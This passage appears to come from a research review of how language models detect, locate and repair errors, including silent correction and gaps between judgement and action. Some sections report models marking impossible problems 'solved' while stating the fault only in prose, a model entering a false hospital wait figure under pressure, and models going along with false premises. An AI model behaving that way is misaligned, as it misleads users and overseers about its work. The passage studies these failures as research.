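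Two newer models gave similar results without a verdict. GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. GPT-5-mini had little room to improve. The study did not run the oracle test on either model, so it is unclear how well they repair errors they are told about.

Other experiments suggest that outside information is necessary for fixing some errors and only useful for fixing others. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) intervened in the incorrect traces of small reasoning models. Where the model seemed to lack knowledge, a relevant hint that did not give away the answer helped much more than a prompt to reflect or a hint from an unrelated problem. At other points, the model could recover through further reasoning alone.

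In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 70% of the issues in a set of naturally occurring replies without seeing feedback, and 89% with it. A small model resolved 26% without feedback and 53% with it. Feedback helped both models, but the large one didn't need it for most of its repairs.

### When there is little worth keeping

Knowing the location of an error helps most when the steps before it are correct. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) examined how often those steps were correct for LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model from 2023 that scored 27.8% on a school maths test.

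In 67% of the model's failures, every equation in the trace was true. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model starts by multiplying 16 by 3, does the remaining arithmetic correctly and gets $82 instead of $18. About half of the failures with a false equation had it in the first step. Hegde concludes that at most 16% of failures had a correct beginning that a repair could keep, and that repairing the others means solving the problem again.

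The 16% is probably too low, because Hegde counts only correct beginnings that end at a false equation. A trace with two sensible steps followed by the wrong operation has a correct beginning but no false equation, so it is not counted. Stronger models also seem to fail differently. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human graders checked every step of the solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 produced for difficult maths problems. The errors tended to come in the middle, after several steps.

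Hegde's account of when a retry is worthwhile does not depend on that estimate. Suppose a detector flags some answers and the model tries each of them again. Let R be the share of flagged wrong answers that the retry fixes and D the share of flagged right answers that it breaks. The retries raise accuracy only if the proportion of flagged answers that are really wrong exceeds

D / (R + D)

In the experiment, a program that checked the arithmetic and structure of each trace flagged 540 answers, of which 473 (87.6%) were wrong. Retrying fixed 58 of the 473 wrong answers (12.3%) and broke 50 of the 67 right ones (74.6%). At those rates, at least 85.9% of the flagged answers had to be wrong for the retries to fix more answers than they broke. The program only narrowly exceeded that threshold, so the retries produced a net gain of just 8 correct answers across 1,319 questions.

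With the same number of retries and the same repair rate, a perfect detector would add about 66 correct answers. Raising the repair rate to 50% with the existing detector would add about 187.

Hegde also tried a better error detector, which turns the trace into a formula, changes one number in the question, and checks whether the formula predicts the model's answer to the new question. This detector flagged 81% of the traces with a wrong plan or a misread question, most of which the first detector had missed, but it also flagged 46% of correct traces. Using it to choose between the first answer and the retry brought accuracy to 29.0%, not a significant improvement.

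### Which ability limits a model

The stage that limits self-correction varies by model and task. Noticing fails first when a model flags its right answers nearly as often as its wrong ones. On the film reviews in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, models changed wrong ratings 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones, and every model's ratings became less accurate. Samanta and colleagues found the same weakness when they replaced the oracle's verdicts with the model's own. The models flagged 68% of wrong answers but also about a third of right ones, and the full procedure made 10.9% of the right answers wrong while fixing 6.2% of the wrong ones.

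Locating the error is the main obstacle when a model has started a long problem well and can finish it correctly from there. The sign of this is that backtracking to the error's true location works much better than backtracking to a random one, as in the bracket task. A model that can solve a short problem from scratch may not need to know where the error is.

When a model has been told that its answer is wrong, or where the error is, and still fails to correct it, the limit is its ability to repair. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), a feedback model with access to nearly complete correct answers wrote specific comments on each failed attempt, and the solver tried again. The solvers consistently levelled off below the accuracy they should have reached with that help. The study attributes most of the remaining errors to the solvers' failure to take in the feedback, and fewer to faults in the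 feedback.

Improving one ability therefore does not necessarily improve the result. In Li's test, GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, yet they corrected their errors at similar rates. Both rates were 1.6 to 1.7 times that of a stronger DeepSeek model. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct.

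## Corrections of errors the model cannot locate

In Li's test, Claude 3 Haiku corrected more of its wrong answers than it identified as wrong. It may have detected those errors without reporting them when asked. It may also have solved the problems again from scratch, which doesn't require detecting the error.

### The accuracy-correction paradox

Li selected 500 of the harder school maths problems in GSM8K. Each met at least two of three conditions: a question longer than 100 characters, a solution with at least four computations, and a solution with at least three different operations. Three models made 346 errors between them. Li then gave each model its own wrong solutions and asked it to judge them, to check and correct them, to correct them with a hint about where the error was, and to check and re-solve them over up to three rounds.

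| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Errors | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Detected | 17 (56.7%) | 137 (81.5%) | 15 (10.1%) |
| Corrected in one pass | 5 (16.7%) | 45 (26.8%) | 43 (29.1%) |
| Corrected with a hint | 8 (26.7%) | 26 (15.5%) | 19 (12.8%) |
| Corrected over three rounds | 6 (20.0%) | 114 (67.9%) | 90 (60.8%) |

The most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. Li's proposed explanation, the error depth hypothesis, is that weaker models make many shallow errors, such as slips in arithmetic, that rechecking can fix. Stronger models make fewer errors, but these tend to come from misunderstanding the problem or planning the solution badly, so checking the steps does not fix them. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. *Which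 Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* already cites both the paradox and the hypothesis as findings.

The paradox is based on very few problems. GPT-3.5 and Haiku together corrected 27.8% of their errors in one pass. At that rate DeepSeek would have corrected about eight of its 30 errors, but it corrected only five. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek runs from 6% to 35%, which contains the interval for GPT-3.5 (20% to 34%) and most of Haiku's (22% to 37%).

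The error types don't fit the hypothesis well either. Of Haiku's errors, 63% were in the setup or the logic, compared with 38% of GPT-3.5's, yet Haiku corrected slightly more. These labels are unreliable, because each model classified its own errors and Haiku had denied making most of them. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, conceptual errors accounted for 24.2% of successful self-corrections and calculation errors for 25.1%. Models can therefore correct some conceptual errors, but these figures don't show how often they succeed with each type.

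### What the detection and hint scores can show

Like the snowballing study, Li's detection test gave the models only incorrect output to judge. GPT-3.5's 81.5% may therefore reflect a general tendency to label output wrong, and Haiku's 10.1% a general tendency to label it correct.

The correction test has the same gap. Haiku had 352 right answers, and if the same prompt had made it get 12.2% of them wrong, the new errors would have cancelled out its 43 corrections. For DeepSeek, getting about 1% of its 470 right answers wrong would have cancelled out its corrections.

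Li writes that hints about the error's location hurt all the models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight. The other two models made far fewer corrections with hints. The models generated the hints themselves, and Li doesn't report how often the hints gave the right step. Since correct locations help models fix errors, many of the hints were probably wrong.

Without hints, Haiku probably made its corrections by re-solving the problem rather than by finding and fixing the faulty step. If it had been finding and fixing that step, naming it first should not have reduced the number of corrections by more than half. A hint, especially a wrong one, interferes with re-solving because it ties the model to the solution it needs to abandon.

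### Three rounds or three retries

Li describes Haiku's three rounds as a sixfold improvement that makes up for weak detection. But this compares 60.8% of errors corrected with 10.1% detected. Against the 29.1% corrected in one pass, the rate only doubled, and repetition alone could do that. If each retry independently fixes a share p of the wrong answers, then n retries fix

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Haiku, p is 0.291, so three retries should fix 64%, slightly more than the 60.8% observed. The formula gives 61% for GPT-3.5, below the observed 67.9%, and 42% for DeepSeek, more than twice the observed 20%.

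The comparison is rough because the retries were not independent. Li set the temperature to zero, so an identical prompt should produce an identical answer. Answers in later rounds could differ only if the prompts did, perhaps by including the latest attempt, but Li doesn't give the prompt for these rounds. The scoring is also unclear, because Li defines success as the maximum correction rate across rounds and states no stopping rule. If a problem counted as corrected once any round got it right, the experimenter, not the model, identified the successful attempt.

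The formula also assumes that every error is equally easy to fix. Suppose half of the errors each have a 58% chance of being fixed on any retry, and the other half are never fixed. The first retry still fixes 29% of all errors on average, but three retries now fix only 46%. DeepSeek's results look like an extreme case, since its first round fixed six errors and the next two fixed no more.

A proper baseline would give the model the question again without its old solution. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran this comparison on 378 short programming tasks with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. When a program failed its tests, the model got up to eight more tries at a temperature of 0.8. The table gives the percentage of failed tasks that each model then solved, calculated from the published pass rates.

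| Model size | Failed at first | Question only | With failed program | With program and test output | Same, after diagnosing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 164 | 42 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 3 billion | 152 | 45 | 28 | 34 | 36 |
| 7 billion | 110 | 38 | 32 | 35 | 41 |

The two smaller models did best when the prompt omitted their failed program. Verma attributes this to anchoring. With the old program in the prompt, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% without it. For the largest model, the differences were not significant.

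Li's correction prompt included the old solution, so a fresh attempt might have fixed more than 29% of Haiku's errors. Retrying the problems is enough to explain Haiku's results.

Verma's figures also conflict with the paradox. When the models received the failed program and the test output, the larger ones repaired a larger share of their failures. However, the test output showed that the program was wrong, so the models did not have to detect the error themselves.

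### Errors that survive every retry

A narrower version of the error depth hypothesis has better evidence. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that a model repeated every time from those that varied. Across Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, the varying errors fell sharply with model size, while the repeated errors stayed level or increased slightly.

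Repeated errors would therefore make up a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes, and retries seldom fix them. Experimenters can measure "depth" this way without asking the model to classify its errors. The questions were on trivia and science, so the pattern may not hold for maths.

Faulty test questions could also make DeepSeek seem worse at correcting its errors than it is. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found errors in about 5% of GSM8K questions. One begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls". At that rate, Li's 500 problems would include about 25 faulty ones, almost as many as DeepSeek's 30 errors. Checking cannot reliably correct an answer that is marked wrong only because the answer key is wrong. If half of DeepSeek's errors came from faulty questions, it corrected five of its 15 real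 errors, a higher rate than either weaker model's. The weaker models made so many real errors that faulty questions would affect their rates much less.

Tan and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way. Of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B repeated every time, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made only 9.6%, so most of them seem to come from the model rather than the question.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

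Reasoning models can also correct an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes at the start of reasoning traces. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models, here called R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B, that were trained on reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1.

One example uses the duck-egg problem that LLaMA-2-7B-chat got wrong in Hegde's study. The planted text wrongly gives six as the sum of the three eggs the owner eats and the four she bakes with. R1-32B continues from this error, calculates that ten eggs are left and concludes in its trace that she earns $20. In the answer after the trace, it adds three and four correctly and gives the right figure, $18.

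On GSM8K problems, the three R1 models corrected the planted error silently, giving a right answer after a wrong trace, in 55% to 78% of all runs, and openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 42.7% of runs and silently in 20.1%. Phan and colleagues call the silent corrections "hidden self-correction" and argue that the models detect the error internally.

The researchers varied the experiment to test whether the models were instead remembering the answers from training, or ignoring the trace and solving the problem again. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the trace was wrong but the answer was right.

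| Version | Qwen3-4B | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 55 | 77 | 74 |
| New problems with other numbers and names | 49 | 69 | 71 | 72 |
| Question hidden during the answer | 12 | 41 | 62 | 67 |
| Answer begins "Based on my thinking above" | 12 | 32 | 55 | 63 |
| Trace ends right after the planted error | 81 | 67 | 78 | 80 |

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results, because the problems are new. The other controls do not rule out that the model solves the problem again. When the question is hidden, the trace still contains the facts that the owner eats three eggs and bakes with four, so the model can redo the sum from the trace. The required opening words are meant to make the model rely on its trace, but they cannot guarantee that it does. In the published examples of both versions, the model works through the whole problem again, starting with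 3 + 4 = 7.

The last row supports re-solving more than hidden detection. When the trace stopped right after the planted sum, the models had almost no reasoning to rely on and had to solve most of the problem in the answer. They succeeded in 67% to 81% of runs. For the R1 models, that is close to or above the original rate of silent correction, so re-solving could account for most of those corrections.

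A more direct test would make the model give its final number immediately after the corrupted trace, so that it could not work out a new solution. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. For six models, including the same three R1 models, they altered the conclusion of a trace and compared immediate answers with answers that came after an explanation. The models often added reasoning in the answer stage, and their final answers often differed from the trace's conclusion.

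Silent correction is also rare when the error is the model's own. On unaltered GSM8K problems, Phan and colleagues' figures imply that only 5% to 11% of wrong traces led to a right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for silent corrections of models' own errors and found them only on problems the models had probably seen in training.

Phan and colleagues infer that the models do not use their hidden ability on ordinary traces. A simpler explanation for why the models correct planted errors more often than their own is that they solve the problem again. The planted errors are slips in problems the models can nearly always solve, so a second attempt usually succeeds. A model's own errors come disproportionately from problems it finds hard, where a second attempt is likely to fail as well.

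### The proposed internal mechanism

Phan and colleagues also looked for the correction inside the models. At each layer, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these activations over the words of the final answer, once for runs with a silent correction and once for normal runs with a correct trace. They subtracted the second average from the first and called the result the critique vector.

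A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, separated the two kinds of run almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.996. But in the original version of the experiment, it also labelled 64% to 68% of runs with uncorrected errors as corrected, so part of what it detected was probably the corrupted trace, which only one of the two kinds of run contained.

A second probe, trained only on runs with corrupted traces, separated corrected from uncorrected runs with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. Since all of these traces were corrupted, the probe can't be detecting corruption alone. But its activations come from the answer itself, when the model has already either written 3 + 4 = 7 or repeated the mistake, so the result doesn't show that the model detected the error before fixing it. The probe may be picking up a disagreement between the answer and the trace, which would also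 occur if the model had re-solved the problem.

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. When the researchers added the critique vector while a model searched other solutions for mistakes, its accuracy on BIG-Bench Mistake rose by 1.3 to 7.3 points, depending on the model. Subtracting the vector lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 5.1 points. A vector made from the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. On problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B scored 77% without intervention, nearly 90% with the vector added, and slightly above 50% with it subtracted.

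The vector therefore affects how readily a model finds and corrects mistakes. The words most closely associated with it include "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B, and "Wait" and "however" in R1-32B, which suggests a general tendency to object or reconsider. That tendency could help a model find errors even if it did not cause the silent corrections.

The gains on ordinary problems were small and uneven. On GSM8K, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's score from 57.7% to 62.9%, left R1-8B's unchanged and lowered R1-14B's by one point. These results are hard to interpret because elsewhere in the same study Qwen3-4B scored about 96% on GSM8K without the vector.

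### Evidence of knowledge without report

The size of an error can help distinguish re-solving from silent detection, because a model that ignores its earlier reasoning and starts again should succeed equally often whether the planted number is slightly wrong or absurd. Two years before Phan and colleagues described hidden self-correction as previously undocumented, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They raised a number in a correct solution by either 1 or 101 and let GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus or Llama 3 70B continue. Human annotators recorded whether the model reached the right answer and whether it pointed out the error.

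All three models recovered more often from the large errors. In Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, most of the increase came from silent recoveries, so these models responded to how wrong the number was without mentioning it. This is better evidence of unreported knowledge than the higher rates in Phan and colleagues' study. The knowledge may be quite crude, since an implausible number could simply have less influence on the next step.

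In GPT-4, larger errors led to more open corrections and fewer silent ones. Open corrections also depended heavily on the available evidence: they were most common when the original number appeared earlier in the text and least common when the wrong number appeared twice. Silent recoveries varied less. Yee and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of recovery have different mechanisms. A mixture of noticing the error and re-solving the problem would produce much the same pattern if GPT-4's silent recoveries came mostly from re-solving.

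A model may also hold useful information that doesn't appear in its reasoning or its answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied activations from reasoning traces into new runs of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For almost every GSM8K problem, including those where the original reasoning had ended in a wrong answer, at least one copy led to the right answer. Replacing the successful activations with random numbers preserved only 20.7% of the successes, so their content mattered. But a problem counted as a success if any one of many copies worked, and the experimenters needed the correct answer to know which one had. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could have identified the right answer itself.

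Even when a model can tell that reasoning is useless, it may not recover from it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted reasoning about a different question into the traces of R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the models identified such reasoning as irrelevant with high accuracy when asked separately, but they tended to continue it when it appeared in their own traces, and their scores fell sharply. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from short irrelevant passages. As in Li's detection test, the correct verdict was always negative, so the identification scores may be too high. Inserting incorrect solutions also caused large drops in score, and the models were much worse at recognising those solutions as wrong than at solving the problems from scratch.

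## Replies that state a fault and carry on regardless

In most of the tests so far, a model gave its answer to one prompt and its verdict to another, so a difference between the prompts could explain a conflict between the two. When a single reply contains both, as in the falling-block puzzle, a difference between prompts cannot explain the conflict.

### Impossible problems marked as solved

The best evidence on such replies comes from engineering. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair consists of a solvable problem and a version in which one changed value or assumption makes the situation physically impossible.

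In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down, and the loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge at that end shows it has moved down 2.84 mm. In other impossible problems, the load on a beam exceeds what it can carry without collapsing, or a turbine disk spins faster than its bursting speed.

Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn that a problem might be faulty. A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or if it left out a required answer. The table shows results for some of the models.

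| Model | Possible problems solved | Impossible problems rejected | Not rejected, but fault stated | Other failures to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
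| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 25 |

The test includes possible problems so that a model doesn't get credit for rejecting everything. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems but also 14 possible ones. Its stated reason was always that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems, and all 12 replies stated the fault in the problem. In 11 replies, the model answered a corrected version and marked the original "solved". In one reply, about a beam, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the problem's model of the bed, then ignored the reading and correctly solved the rest. Eight of the 11 replies were to problems with gauges of this kind.

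The older Sonnet 5 mostly failed in a different way. On 14 of the 30 impossible problems, it ran a check that should have exposed the fault but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it took the gauge reading on the beam as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Two AI models sorted the replies into these categories without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed well, but no human expert checked the labels.

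### Whether "solved" was a false report

On a charitable reading of the 11 replies, "solved" honestly described what the model had done. The prompt offered only two statuses, and "cannot solve" would also have been misleading for the beam, because the loads and the bed are enough to answer every question asked. Anyone who reads the whole reply can see the objection and work out which problem the numbers answer. On this reading, the model's judgement did affect its output, by leading it to ignore the gauge.

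This explanation is probably right about much of what happened, but it doesn't explain why the same model treated similar faults differently. Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 each rejected four of the six problems with a contradictory gauge and repaired the other two. The correction was also easy to miss, because in five of the 11 replies it appeared only in the prose, not in the structured answer at the end. A program that reads only the status would treat all 11 as ordinary solutions.

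The charitable reading fails for replies that state a fault and then carry on with the calculation anyway. Opus 5 did this once, when it noted that a load was beyond the point of collapse and then used that load to calculate a bending moment. Opus 4.8 did it in five of its eight replies that stated a fault. In one of these, it gave a contact pressure for a disk that, according to the stated data, had come loose from its shaft. Across all 14 models, nine of 420 replies did this.

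The study shows that a model can state a correct judgement but leave it out of the part of the reply that other software acts on. It doesn't test whether models repair their own errors, because in every case the fault was in the question rather than in the model's own work.

### Changing the status on offer

Yang and Wang later retested four of the models with the original prompt and with a new one that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The table shows how the results changed from the original prompt to the new one.

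| Model | Pairs | Impossible problems rejected | Possible problems solved | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Most of the failures to reject therefore depended on how the model could report a fault. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 had stated the fault in all of their earlier failures, so the new status may have just given them a place to report it. That can't explain the whole effect, because Opus 4.8 had mostly not mentioned the fault and also rejected all 30 problems with the new prompt. Asking for the type of defect also suggests that there may be one. Three of the four models solved fewer of the solvable problems with the new prompt, and Sonnet 5.5 did slightly worse overall.

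Results on a separate set of simpler mechanics problems also suggest that models often don't look for faults unless prompted. When asked to check worked solutions, Opus 4.8 located all 21 planted errors. It rejected only 6 of 20 impossible problems under the ordinary prompt, but 17 when the prompt included an instruction to check for faults and a "flawed" status.

The retest also shows that these counts can vary widely between runs. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three earlier runs, but it rejected only 12 in the retest with the same prompt. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the served model or whether the same model's results vary this much. Nobody classified the new replies, so it is unknown whether Opus 5 stated the fault in its 18 new failures.

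### A correct calculation followed by a different choice

A model can also work out which action to take and then take a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* using multi-armed bandits, games in which each of several buttons gives a random reward around an unknown average. The player has to balance pressing the buttons that have given high rewards against trying new ones.

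Google's Gemma2 27B played 64 of these games for 50 steps each. The prompt at every step included instructions to write out a standard strategy called UCB (upper confidence bound), calculate a score for each button and act on the scores. A button's score is its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the player presses that button. The model gave its calculation and its choice in the same reply.

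The model's scores ranked the right button first in 87% of replies. Even with correct scores, it chose that button only 21% of the time. It made what Schmied and colleagues call the greedy choice, the best-scoring button among those it had already tried, 58% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy choice.)

A difference in prompts cannot explain this conflict. But the failure is narrower than its usual name, the "knowing-doing gap", suggests. By the study's definitions, the right choice and the greedy choice differ only when the model hasn't yet tried the right button. Gemma2 failed mainly because it avoided untried buttons. In a related experiment, the system tried every button at the start, and the model then played almost as well as UCB. Gemma2 is also an old model with no special training in long reasoning, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

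### Gaps that depend on a separate query

Most other studies of this gap check what the model knows in one query and observe what it does in another, so they have the same weakness as the earlier tests that used separate prompts.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,194 moves by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a small maze. The model saw the whole maze at each step and had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases chosen for close study, it walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked, that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues note that such answers may contain information the model didn't use when it moved.

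Researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed from an optimal one to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of these cases, it still correctly answered all six questions about its current situation, which covered neighbouring walls, the key and the door. A model can answer all six without knowing which route is shortest, so these 66 changes don't show that it knowingly chose a worse move.

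The study's main measure, the belief-action gap, is the value a model loses by not taking the best move given its beliefs:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

Okcu and colleagues estimated the beliefs from the model's internal activations and the values from its past moves. The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned, which suggests that reasoning makes moves more consistent with beliefs. But the estimated values predicted only 29% of the immediate moves and 45% of the moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions. Part of the fall may therefore come from the values being estimated better after reasoning.

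The model's written reasoning did affect its moves. When the experimenters added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second-choice move was correct, the model switched to that move in 62.5% of cases where its confidence in its first choice had been at least 95%. It always switched where its confidence had been below 70%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

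Reasoning has mixed effects on the use of tools such as search engines. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models which tools a task required, then let them attempt the task in a separate run. Their directional gap is the share of tasks on which a model judges correctly but acts wrongly, minus the share on which it judges wrongly but acts correctly. The table gives this gap in percentage points for models with and without reasoning.

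| Model | Tool needed: standard → reasoning | No tool needed: standard → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 42.6 → 2.0 | −37.2 → 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 6.8 → 4.5 | 17.6 → 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 → 3.9 | 8.6 → 33.7 |

When a task needed a tool, the reasoning versions were better at acting on their correct judgements. When a task didn't need one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged this correctly more often with reasoning (45% of tasks, up from 29%) but acted on that judgement less often, usually calling a tool anyway. An unnecessary call wastes time and money but can be a reasonable precaution, so it is weaker evidence of a failure than omitting a required tool.

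Judgement and action can disagree even when the directional gap is small. On tasks that needed tools for only some steps, GPT-4o's two kinds of mismatch each had a rate of 4.9%, so its gap was zero. On 89% of those tasks, it got both the judgement and the action wrong.

### Corrections that disappear in routine tasks

A model may also leave out a correction because the user has asked for something else. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 300 requests with a false premise, such as one to summarise Einstein's Nobel speech on relativity (the prize was for work on the photoelectric effect). They gave each model the requests both alone and within longer tasks that described the user's background and specified the output.

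GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of the false premises when they appeared alone, but went along with 259 of those (90%) when they appeared within a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went along with 31% of the ones it had corrected, and Qwen3.5-Plus, the most resistant model, with 19%.

These rates probably overstate the problem. The longer prompts included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, so a model that left out the correction was partly following instructions. The researchers also wrote up to ten longer prompts for each premise and reported how many it took to suppress a correction, with medians from one to four. A premise therefore seems to have counted if any of its prompts suppressed the correction. If each of ten prompts independently had a 20% chance of doing so, 89% of premises would count.

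Chen and colleagues argue that the models still register errors they don't correct. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 134 false claims that it corrected when they were presented alone but not within a task, and measured how unexpected the words of each claim were to the model in both settings. The measurements were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.96). This shows that the model processed the words similarly in both settings, but not that it identified the claims as false. An unusual true claim can also be unexpected, and the study only compared the same false claims across the two settings.

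### Why these rates need a baseline

Random variation can make a model act against its own judgment, which may look like weakness of will. Suppose a model picks at random between a right and a wrong option, once when it judges and once when it acts. Its two choices will differ half the time. A quarter of the time, it will judge correctly and then take the wrong option, without any pressure to do so.

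*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares what a model judges to be right with what it does. In one scenario, Dana has to enter a hospital's average emergency wait, which is 38 minutes. If the figure is below 30, the hospital will receive a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. One prompt describes Dana in the third person and asks which option is right. Another puts the model in Dana's place and asks it to act. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, consistently judged that Dana should enter 38, but in Dana's place it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

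In 19% of the scenarios selected for analysis, the model usually took an option it had judged wrong. Reblitz-Richardson also ran each scenario without the incentive to measure the effect of pressure, and the rate was still 10%. In the scenarios where both versions could be compared, pressure added 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 19. The effect was 5.4 points (2.1 to 8.6) on a finer measure based on the probability the model gave to the wrong option. The effect of pressure is probably real, but much smaller than the headline 19%.

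Even without pressure, the model's actions sometimes conflict with its judgements because the two prompts differed in other ways. The model could reason before it judged, but it had to choose its action with a single letter. Its judgement also changed in 30% of scenarios when the question was reworded.

Reblitz-Richardson compares this with an earlier study, in which 47.6% of 351 paired choices by nine models changed between judging and acting. That study sampled each choice once and counted changes in either direction. It did not measure how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question again, so we can't tell how many of the changes were due to the switch from judging to acting.

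The choice of scenarios can also create an apparent effect. The 19% comes from scenarios selected because OLMo-3 had chosen the wrong option in at least some attempts. With a similar selection, Tulu 3, another Ai2 model, showed an effect of 5.1 points, but the difference disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson applied the same selection to the versions without pressure.

Over all 586 scenarios, pressure added 1.8 points for OLMo-3 and 2.8 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It had no detectable effect on Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or gpt-oss-20b without reasoning. Tulu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct share the same pretrained model, so the difference between them must come from their later training.

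## Looking for an error signal inside the model and testing whether it is used

Most of the tests so far use a model's text to infer what information it has. But its activations may contain information about an error even when the text does not. Researchers look for that information with probes, and some then change the activations to see whether the output changes.

### How a probe works

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a typical procedure:

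1. A model solves 100 maths problems step by step, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. For each solution, they record the activations at one layer for the last token. This gives a list h of a few thousand numbers.
3. They choose a weight for each number (together called w) and a constant b, so that the formula below gives high values for wrong solutions and low values for right ones.
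4. They repeat this for other layers, keep the layer that works best, and test the probe on new problems.

P(error) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the products, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The usual score for a probe is its AUROC.

The probe is trained with an answer key that the model never sees. A high score means that the activations differ between right and wrong answers, but not that anything in the model responds to the difference. A probe tests only whether the model contains the information, meaning that someone can read it from the activations. It doesn't test whether the model uses the information, meaning that changing it would change what the model does, or whether the model can report it when asked.

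Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, expressed the difference between contained and used information as a ratio:

I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

V is the correct answer, H the activations and Y the model's choice. I is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable contains about another. The ratio I(V; Y) / I(V; H) can't exceed 1, because the model computes its choice from H. A low ratio means that the activations contain much more information about the correct answer than the choice does.

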